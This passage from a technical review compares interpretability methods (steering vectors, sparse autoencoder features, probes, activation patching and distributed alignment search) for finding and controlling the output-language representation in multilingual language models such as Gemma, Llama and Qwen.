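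The ranking of the steering methods varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, the unfiltered SAE vector scored highest at 22.5, followed by difference in means at 21.7 and LangFIR at 20.0. Because the ranking changes this much between tasks and models, it is weak evidence of which method has found the better language direction.

Prompting has also done well at steering concepts other than language. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on English concepts and reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to the summary in *CLaS-Bench*, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning and methods that change activations, including SAEs and difference in means. SAEs therefore do relatively poorly at steering other concepts as well as language. Whether activation steering beats prompting seems to depend on the task, as the results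 for Aya and for translation also suggest.

### Switching the language with one feature

*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* tests how well a single feature can steer the output language. It uses Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French as target languages. For each layer, it runs 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model, finds the features whose average strengths differ most between the English and translated sentences, and keeps the top three for steering tests.

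The edit increases one feature's strength by the difference between its average strengths in the two languages. If a French feature averages 40 on French and 2 on English, the edit adds 38 to its current strength, decodes that change and adds the result to the activation. The reconstruction error stays in the activation because only the change passes through the decoder.

This produced the target language in up to 90% of outputs, with the best results in middle and late layers. The 90% figure describes the most successful condition, not an average over languages and layers. After the prompt "Artificial intelligence is important because", one edit made Gemma-2-9B continue in French with "c'est le futur". The Spanish continuation was a fluent but strange statement that humans have an intelligence no other animal can have because it cannot think like a human being. A language classifier would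 count this as a complete success because it checks only which language the output is in.

Success with an edit of this size is more informative than success at an arbitrary strength, because shifting one feature by its natural difference between languages is less likely to push the activation far outside its usual range. But real French text also changes many other features, so the model would not normally compute the edited activation.

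The experiment shows that one SAE feature can be enough to steer the output language. It did not compare the feature with a probe or with difference in means, so it does not show that the feature is better than a direction found with labels.

### Better dictionaries and better layers

Some of the SAEs' weakness could come from their training data, since the multilingual SAEs in *Multilingual Steering by Design* generally steered better than the English-only ones. Both kinds were trained quite briefly. The main text describes a corpus of 2.1 billion tokens, but the appendix gives 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens. That is about 6 million tokens per language if spread evenly over 21 languages.

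The paper's translation test creates a conflict between the prompt and the vector. For example, the model receives an English sentence with translation instructions in German, while the vector steers it toward French. The reported scores are averages over all pairs of 20 languages. A second test uses summaries of English articles in five languages.

The results are differences from existing public SAEs, so they cannot be compared directly with those of the other studies or used to rank SAEs against probes. They do help explain why the unfiltered SAE vector failed on Llama. The public Llama-Scope SAEs, which Wong and colleagues also used, gave negligible gains at every layer. Language vectors computed from these SAEs' features were less distinct from one another than those computed from the residual stream.

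The paper also proposes a rule for choosing the layer before any steering takes place. At each layer, it computes one vector per language, which is that language's average minus the average of all the others, and then the correlations between these vectors. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the rule uses

multilinguality = λ₁ / (sum of all eigenvalues)

separability = 1 − multilinguality

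and selects layers where the two are equal, at 0.5. At these layers, a single pattern accounts for half of the variation among the language vectors. In Gemma-2-9B the rule selected layers 14 and 23, and in Llama-3.1-8B the region from 13 to 15. Steering toward a language other than the prompt's worked best near these layers.

The definition of the vectors casts doubt on the proposed interpretation of multilinguality as a measure of structure that all the languages share. Each vector is measured against the average of the other languages, so with equal amounts of text per language, the vectors add up to zero and cannot all point in a similar direction. A large first eigenvalue would then indicate one dominant contrast, such as between Latin and non-Latin scripts. The rule may still select good layers, perhaps for a different reason.

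The best layer for steering also differed between Llama and Gemma. When the vector and the prompt agreed on the language, steering in Llama kept improving toward the last layers, while in Gemma it worked best in earlier ones. *CLaS-Bench* used layer 20 of Llama for difference in means, and Wong and colleagues used layers 18 and 21. Comparisons at a single fixed layer can therefore favour one method by accident, so each method should have its own search over layers and strengths on separate validation text.

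### What a successful switch proves

If adding a vector makes a model answer in Greek, the vector is sufficient to change the output under those conditions, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to choose its language. For example, a vector added near the output could directly raise the probabilities of Greek tokens. The model would then write Greek even if no earlier layer had used that direction to record anything.

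Successful steering doesn't show that the whole vector matters either. In the two-coordinate example, a long enough step along the probe's direction moves *a* to its French value, even though the model doesn't use *b*. Any vector with some component along a direction the model uses may steer the output if it is strong enough and does no other damage. This is probably why difference in means, neurons and probes could all steer Llama to English with scores above 95.

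The required strength is therefore worth reporting along with the success rate, and comparing with the distance between the two languages' average activations. If the French and English averages lie 5 units apart but the vector has to move activations by 50, the model may be reacting to activations that never occur in ordinary text.

Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. The probe's vector might have worked at another layer or strength, or the model might use that direction only in combination with others. A low steering score shows that the vector did not control the output in the tested settings, but the model may still use the information the vector represents.

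When steering switches the output to Greek, the vector may mainly be changing the script, because no other language in the benchmark uses the Greek alphabet. Steering from Spanish to Portuguese is a better test, because the two languages share a script and many words. A switch between languages this similar is good evidence that the vector carries something more specific than an alphabet.

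## Activation patching: whether either method finds the variable the model uses

A steering vector can change the output language by pushing activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Activation patching avoids this by copying in only values that the model computed in another run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that several earlier studies favoured this kind of edit for that reason. Patching also needs no strength setting, one of the choices that made the steering comparisons hard to interpret. The combination of activations can still be unusual, because the copied activation comes from a different prompt than those around it.

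A copied activation that turns Chinese output into English may also contain information about the donor's sentence, and copying the whole vector doesn't identify which direction represents the language. Control donors can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the content. A researcher can then test whether a single direction, or a few SAE features, has the same effect as the whole vector.

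### Four donors for one patch

Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B may translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. The good run is the donor and the bad run is the recipient. Because the data are parallel, both prompts contain the same sentence in different languages. They used an automatic quality score to classify translations as good or bad, and found 22 pairs of translation directions with at least 60 sentences each.

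They patched one vector at a time, at the final colon of the prompt, and only while the model chose the first token of its answer. The model then wrote the rest without further edits, although it could still attend to what the patch had changed. They used four donors:

- The matched donor is the activation from the good run on the same sentence.
- The shuffled donor is the activation from a good run on a different sentence.
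- The mean donor is the average over all the good runs. Averaging shortens a vector, so they rescaled it to the usual length.
- The mean-difference donor keeps the recipient's own activation and adds the average good run minus the average bad run. This is difference in means, used as a steering vector.

If a patch transfers only the language, all four donors should work about equally well. If it also transfers the content of the sentence, the matched donor should do better than the others.

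### English first, content one layer later

In six of the pairs, the donor run translated into English and the recipient run into another language. The table gives the gain in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the characters and words of the output match those of a reference translation. The reference here is the English translation of the recipient's sentence.

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
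|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching from any donor gained less than 2 points. At layer 16, an activation from a run on the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. The wrong-sentence activation also made the model's output closer to an English translation of the recipient's sentence, so the patch set the language while the content still came from the recipient's prompt. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94% of the outputs were in English.

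One pair, Kashmiri to Chinese with Hindi to English as the donor, supplies 500 of the 980 sentences, so the averages depend heavily on it. However, the switch began between layers 15 and 17 in all six pairs.

The mean-difference donor shows that adding one fixed direction is enough to switch the output to English. This direction may contain more than the output language, because the source language also differs in five of the six pairs. In the example above, the difference between the averages includes anything that distinguishes Hindi input from Kashmiri input. The other pair translates Chinese into English or Norwegian, so its source language is fixed.

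To find where content first transfers, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both runs translate into the same language, so a patch couldn't improve the output by changing its language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised chrF++ by 1.79 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. That gap of more than 4 points compares with 0.43 at layer 16. The shuffled donor lowered the score because it came from the wrong sentence, and by layer 17 the activation contained information about what to say.

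The same change was clearer on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with multiple-choice questions about passages in many languages. The patches came from runs in a language in which the model had answered correctly. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near 25%, which is chance with four options. Because the model answers with a letter, its score doesn't depend on how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference.

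### The specific language comes later

When the donor was translating into a language other than English, the switch usually began at layers 22 to 24 and was less complete. Patching switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that Gemma first defaults to English, then adds content, and settles on the target language around layer 24. The early group also includes German, the only other well-resourced language in this set written in Latin script, so the default may be broader than English.

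They also passed the activations at the colon through the model's output layer. When Gemma translated English into Norwegian, the probability of common English words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% at layer 33. This fits the idea that the model defaults to English, but the source sentence was also in English, so the readings may partly reflect the input. Translating from Hindi into Norwegian would be a better test.

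Patching works at the layers where the colon's activation contains enough information to change the output, but the model may have computed that information earlier at other tokens. Patching at layer 10 could fail because attention has not yet moved the information to the colon.

### SAE features and the switch to English

Qian and Scherrer then tested whether a few SAE features could replace the whole vector. They began with the difference between the average donor and recipient activations, r, and measured how much of it the directions of the top 50 features could reproduce in any combination:

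R² = 1 − ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

Here r̂ is the closest vector to r that those 50 directions can form. R² was about 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, where the output switches to English, and returned to 0.76 at layer 17. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised R² at layer 15 only from 0.48 to 0.54.

About half is still far more than the roughly 2% of r that 50 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would reproduce. The best combination of the 50 features would move an activation about halfway along r. Doubling its strength would move the activation the whole way, but also just as far perpendicular to r. The geometry alone doesn't show that such an edit must fail.

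The SAE edits used 3 to 7 features per layer, chosen by checking by hand which ones were active on the relevant languages. One edit subtracted the recipient's language features, another added the donor's, and a third did both. None had any visible effect. English stayed at 0 to 5% of outputs, as in unedited runs, while the matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to 76 to 97%. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength did not help. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for the matched donor at layer 16, between 39 and 91% depending on the pair, but these are still far above 5%.

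The result is strong evidence that no small set of English features controls this switch. It agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding of weak English features with LangFIR. The result is weaker evidence that the SAE lacks the information altogether, because another of Qian and Scherrer's experiments kept many features at once.

In that experiment, they divided the features active in each donor run into shared features, active in at least 90% of the pair's runs, and specific features, active in fewer. They then subtracted the specific features from the donor. At layer 16, 60 to 91% of outputs were still in English with the reduced donor, and the chrF++ gain was 4.6 points higher than with the full donor. Subtracting an equal amount of randomly chosen features lowered the share in English to between 10 and 79%. From layer 17 onward, subtracting the specific features made the donor worse, as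 expected if those features represent the content.

The reduced donor still contained the widely shared features, the SAE's constant vector and the reconstruction error, so the information for the switch must be in one or more of these. It could be spread over many shared features that don't look like language features on inspection. A search for a feature labelled "English" would then miss it.

The signal could also be in the reconstruction error, even though Gemma's SAEs have a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96. Because r is a difference between two averages, it can be much shorter than either one. If r is a fifth as long as a typical activation, an error of 8% of the activation's length is 40% as long as r. Patching in the rebuilt activation ĥ without the error would help determine which explanation is right. If ĥ switches the output to English, the dictionary contains enough of the signal, and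 the problem was the few features selected.

This result is compatible with the earlier successes with one or a few SAE features. Chou and colleagues steered toward Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, but the failure here concerns English. Qian and Scherrer also edited only one token position at one generation step, so features that steer well over a whole answer might still fail this test.

### A language difference that SAE features represent but patching can't change

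For Norwegian against Swedish and Ukrainian against Russian, the top 50 features reproduced 0.91 to 0.95 of the difference at layers 24 and 25, so the SAE represents the difference between related languages well. But the SAE edits again hardly changed the output language. The matched donor also had little effect here, reaching at most 6 or 7%, compared with 0 to 3% without a patch.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that whether a few features can represent a signal is independent of whether the signal controls the output at this position. The failed SAE edits add little evidence here, because copying the entire vector barely changes the output, and a selection of its features can't be expected to do better. The experiment shows that the colon's activation at that layer doesn't determine the choice between Norwegian and Swedish, but the same features might control the choice at other positions.

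One possible explanation is that later layers can still use the rest of the prompt, since the patch changes only the colon and leaves the word "Norwegian" directly before it and the five earlier worked examples in Norwegian. The patch also stops after the first token. Many Norwegian sentences begin with a word that Swedish shares, but an English first word could lead the model to continue in English. In the script experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues, patching only at the first token worked much less often than patching at every token. Repeating the Norwegian patch at every generated token would show whether stopping after the first token is the cause.

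### The same test on Qwen and Llama

The order of the three stages was the same in two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English begins | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content begins to transfer | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| SAE fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |
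| SAE edits switch output to English | No | No | Not tested |

The stages are less distinct in Llama. Its output moves toward English gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small but significant advantage over the shuffled one when the switch to English begins.

The SAE results are much harder to compare. A fidelity of 0.26 means the error is 74% as long as the activation, so the SAE may not capture most of what the whole-vector patch copies. On Qwen, patching in whole donor vectors put 50 to 79% of outputs into English and the SAE edits put almost none, but an SAE this inaccurate could fail for reasons unrelated to language. On Llama, Qian and Scherrer found no feature that was active on only one language and did not run the edit.

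Wong and colleagues did find such features in Llama with SAEs from the same family. They averaged over the tokens of ordinary sentences, while Qian and Scherrer used the colon at the end of a translation prompt. Both findings can be right if the SAEs handle that colon badly. The colon is an unusual token because its activation has to summarize an instruction, five examples and a sentence.

The experiment also doesn't show how SAEs compare with probes, because its successful direction was a difference in means and Qian and Scherrer did not test a trained probe. A difference in means and a trained probe can behave very differently, as they did when steering the output language in *CLaS-Bench*.

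### Localizing a causal variable

Mueller and colleagues give a more general test of whether a direction or feature corresponds to a variable the model uses. A researcher first writes a simple procedure that might describe how the model solves a task. One of their examples is addition with a carry. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while in 30 + 47 the carry is 0. If we set the carry in the first sum to 0 and change nothing else, the procedure gives 32.

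The researcher then does the same to the model. They run it on both sums, take the part of the activation that is supposed to represent the carry, and copy its value from the second run into the first. If the model now answers 32, the test counts as a success. The score is the share of pairs on which the model gives the answer the procedure predicts.

To test for the output language, the model could translate a French sentence into Swedish in the recipient run and a German sentence into English in the donor run. Copying only the output language into the recipient run should produce an English translation of the French sentence. This test is stricter than checking whether the output is in English, because an edit that also copied the German sentence's meaning would fail.

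Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which part of the activation to copy. With a single direction d of length 1, a recipient activation h and a donor activation h_s, the edit is

h′ = h + d(d · h_s − d · h)

This edit replaces the recipient's value along d with the donor's value and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. DAS starts with a random direction, applies the edit to many training pairs, and adjusts d to make the predicted answers more likely. It can learn several perpendicular directions in the same way. The researcher then tests the result on new pairs.

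DAS and probes both use labels, but DAS chooses a direction by how patching along it changes the model's output. In the two-coordinate example from the theory section, copying a French value along the probe's direction would move a, the coordinate the model reads, only about halfway to its French value. Copying along a itself would move it all the way. DAS would therefore favour a, even though the probe's direction classifies the language much more accurately.

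### How SAE features scored

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other methods: using SAE features, principal components, or single coordinates of the activation, and copying the whole activation. For the first three, they trained a mask that switches each feature, component or coordinate on or off to raise the same score. The SAE features were therefore also selected with supervision, and only their directions were fixed in advance.

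The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over layers, for three of the variables: the language of a city, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and the carry.

| Method | City's language, Gemma 2 2B | City's language, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 62 | 63 | 77 | 77 | 54 |
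| Single coordinates | 54 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE features | 53 | 55 | 51 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 45 | 47 | 44 | 46 | 35 |

DAS had the highest average on all of these variables. Part of its lead comes from training its directions on the quantity that the test measures, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that find their directions without supervision. The comparison between SAE features and single coordinates is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask. The SAE features did no better than single coordinates, and on answer position they were clearly worse.

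The language variable in this test is the language spoken in a city, such as French for Paris, not the language of the text, which is English. A model could represent this fact differently from its output language, so the scores are only indirect evidence about language identification.

The city scores are also weaker than they look, because an edit that did nothing would score about 50%. In half of the tests, the prompt is about another attribute, such as the continent, so the edit should leave the answer unchanged. The SAE features scored 53% and 55%. Copying the whole activation does badly because it changes the other attributes too. DAS reached 70% in both models at its best layer, so it only partly isolated the variable.

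MIB did not include a linear probe among these methods. Its results support learning a direction from the model's behaviour, but do not show that a direction trained to classify activations would do as well.

### When the search itself learns the variable

A more flexible search can score higher without finding anything the model uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. On the language of a city in Llama, the team's version with a small neural network and its simpler version both scored 72%, compared with 63% for DAS.

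Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently expressive methods can find almost any variable, including ones absent from the model, much as a flexible probe can memorize random labels. They ask for more controls to check that the variable was in the model rather than learned by the search. One control would be to run the same search on a model with random weights, or on pairs with arbitrary predicted answers. If the search still succeeded on new pairs, its score on the real model would be weak evidence that the model contains the variable. Ordinary DAS is less flexible because it only chooses directions, but it can still fit accidental patterns in the training prompts, so it needs testing on new templates and languages.

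None of the studies discussed here applies DAS to the output language. A direct comparison could use Qian and Scherrer's prompts and copy only the donor activation's component along one direction at a time: the probe's direction, the probe's converted pattern, the difference in means, the DAS direction or the best SAE feature's direction. The test for each would be whether copying that component changes the output language while preserving the sentence's meaning. Copying the component along a random direction would show the smallest effect to expect, and copying the whole vector would show the largest.

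### Shared features for grammar

The SAE results are more encouraging when the variable is a grammatical property. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that track number, gender and tense across 23 languages in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. It used SAEs trained on mostly English text.

Brinkmann and colleagues first trained a linear probe for each property in each language, then used attribution patching to find the SAE features with the most influence on the probes. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch without running it, by multiplying the change in a feature's strength by the slope of the outcome with respect to that feature. If a patch would raise a feature from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. They used a more accurate version that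 averages the slope over several steps.

Different languages shared up to half of the 32 most influential features for a property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Ablating the features shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of features.

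This test is somewhat circular, because the features were chosen for having the greatest effect on the same probes. It shows that the probes depended on these features, but not whether the model does. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the effect on the model's output in a translation experiment. They set a single feature to a chosen value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, then ran the finished translation through an unedited model to see whether the probe's label had changed. For several properties, the label often changed, for example from singular to plural, while the labels for other properties usually stayed the same. One feature could affect grammar in several languages even though the SAE was trained mostly on English.

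The edits usually required strengths outside the range seen in ordinary text, and the strength had to be tuned for each property and language. Some edits produced broken text. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the model's output. Accurate language probes are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

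The study clarifies what language features have to do, although it did not look for them. If the model uses the same plural feature for French and German, something else must determine whether the plural ending is French or German. The study also suggests that SAEs may do better on properties that change from word to word than on language, which stays constant throughout a text.

### Circuits that separate language from meaning

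An Anthropic experiment comes closer to finding the language variable. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how features contributed to the answer. They found features for meaning that the languages shared, and a group of features in the early layers that tracked the language of the prompt. When they replaced this group with the group for another language, the answer changed to that language but was still the opposite of "small". Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", or the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", also changed the answer accordingly in all three languages.

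This is the best evidence that sparse features can isolate a language variable, because the edit changed the language and preserved both the question and the concept. The failed edits in Gemma were made under different conditions. Claude is a far more capable model, and the edit to it only had to change a one-word answer. That edit also replaced a group of features found by tracing their effects, whereas the edit to Gemma added or removed features chosen for the text that activates them. Tracing effects first may explain the different results. The evidence from Claude is narrow, however, since it comes from a few prompts, and the edit from antonym to synonym required six times the features' normal strength.

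The experiments on Claude and Gemma did give consistent results for English. In Claude, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. If the model produces English by default, English may not need a strong feature of its own. That could help explain why SAE features for French or Chinese are often easier to find and use than those for English.

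In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested a similar idea in small models whose training data they controlled. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks at the same layer and later ones, so its features describe steps in the computation. The models had 68 million to 178 million parameters and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in different proportions.

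In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active across languages, while those in early and late layers were more specific to one language. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, so languages can share features without English being dominant. A small set of frequently active features in the final layers helped select the output language, and intervening on them could suppress one language and substitute another. These features came from transcoders trained on equal amounts of all five languages. Public SAEs trained mostly on English lack that advantage, so their failures on Gemma, Qwen and Llama may reflect the particular dictionaries as much as sparse features in general. But Harrasse and colleagues made their edits near the output, where a feature can directly promote the words of a language, so the results are weaker evidence about where the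 model first represents which language to write.
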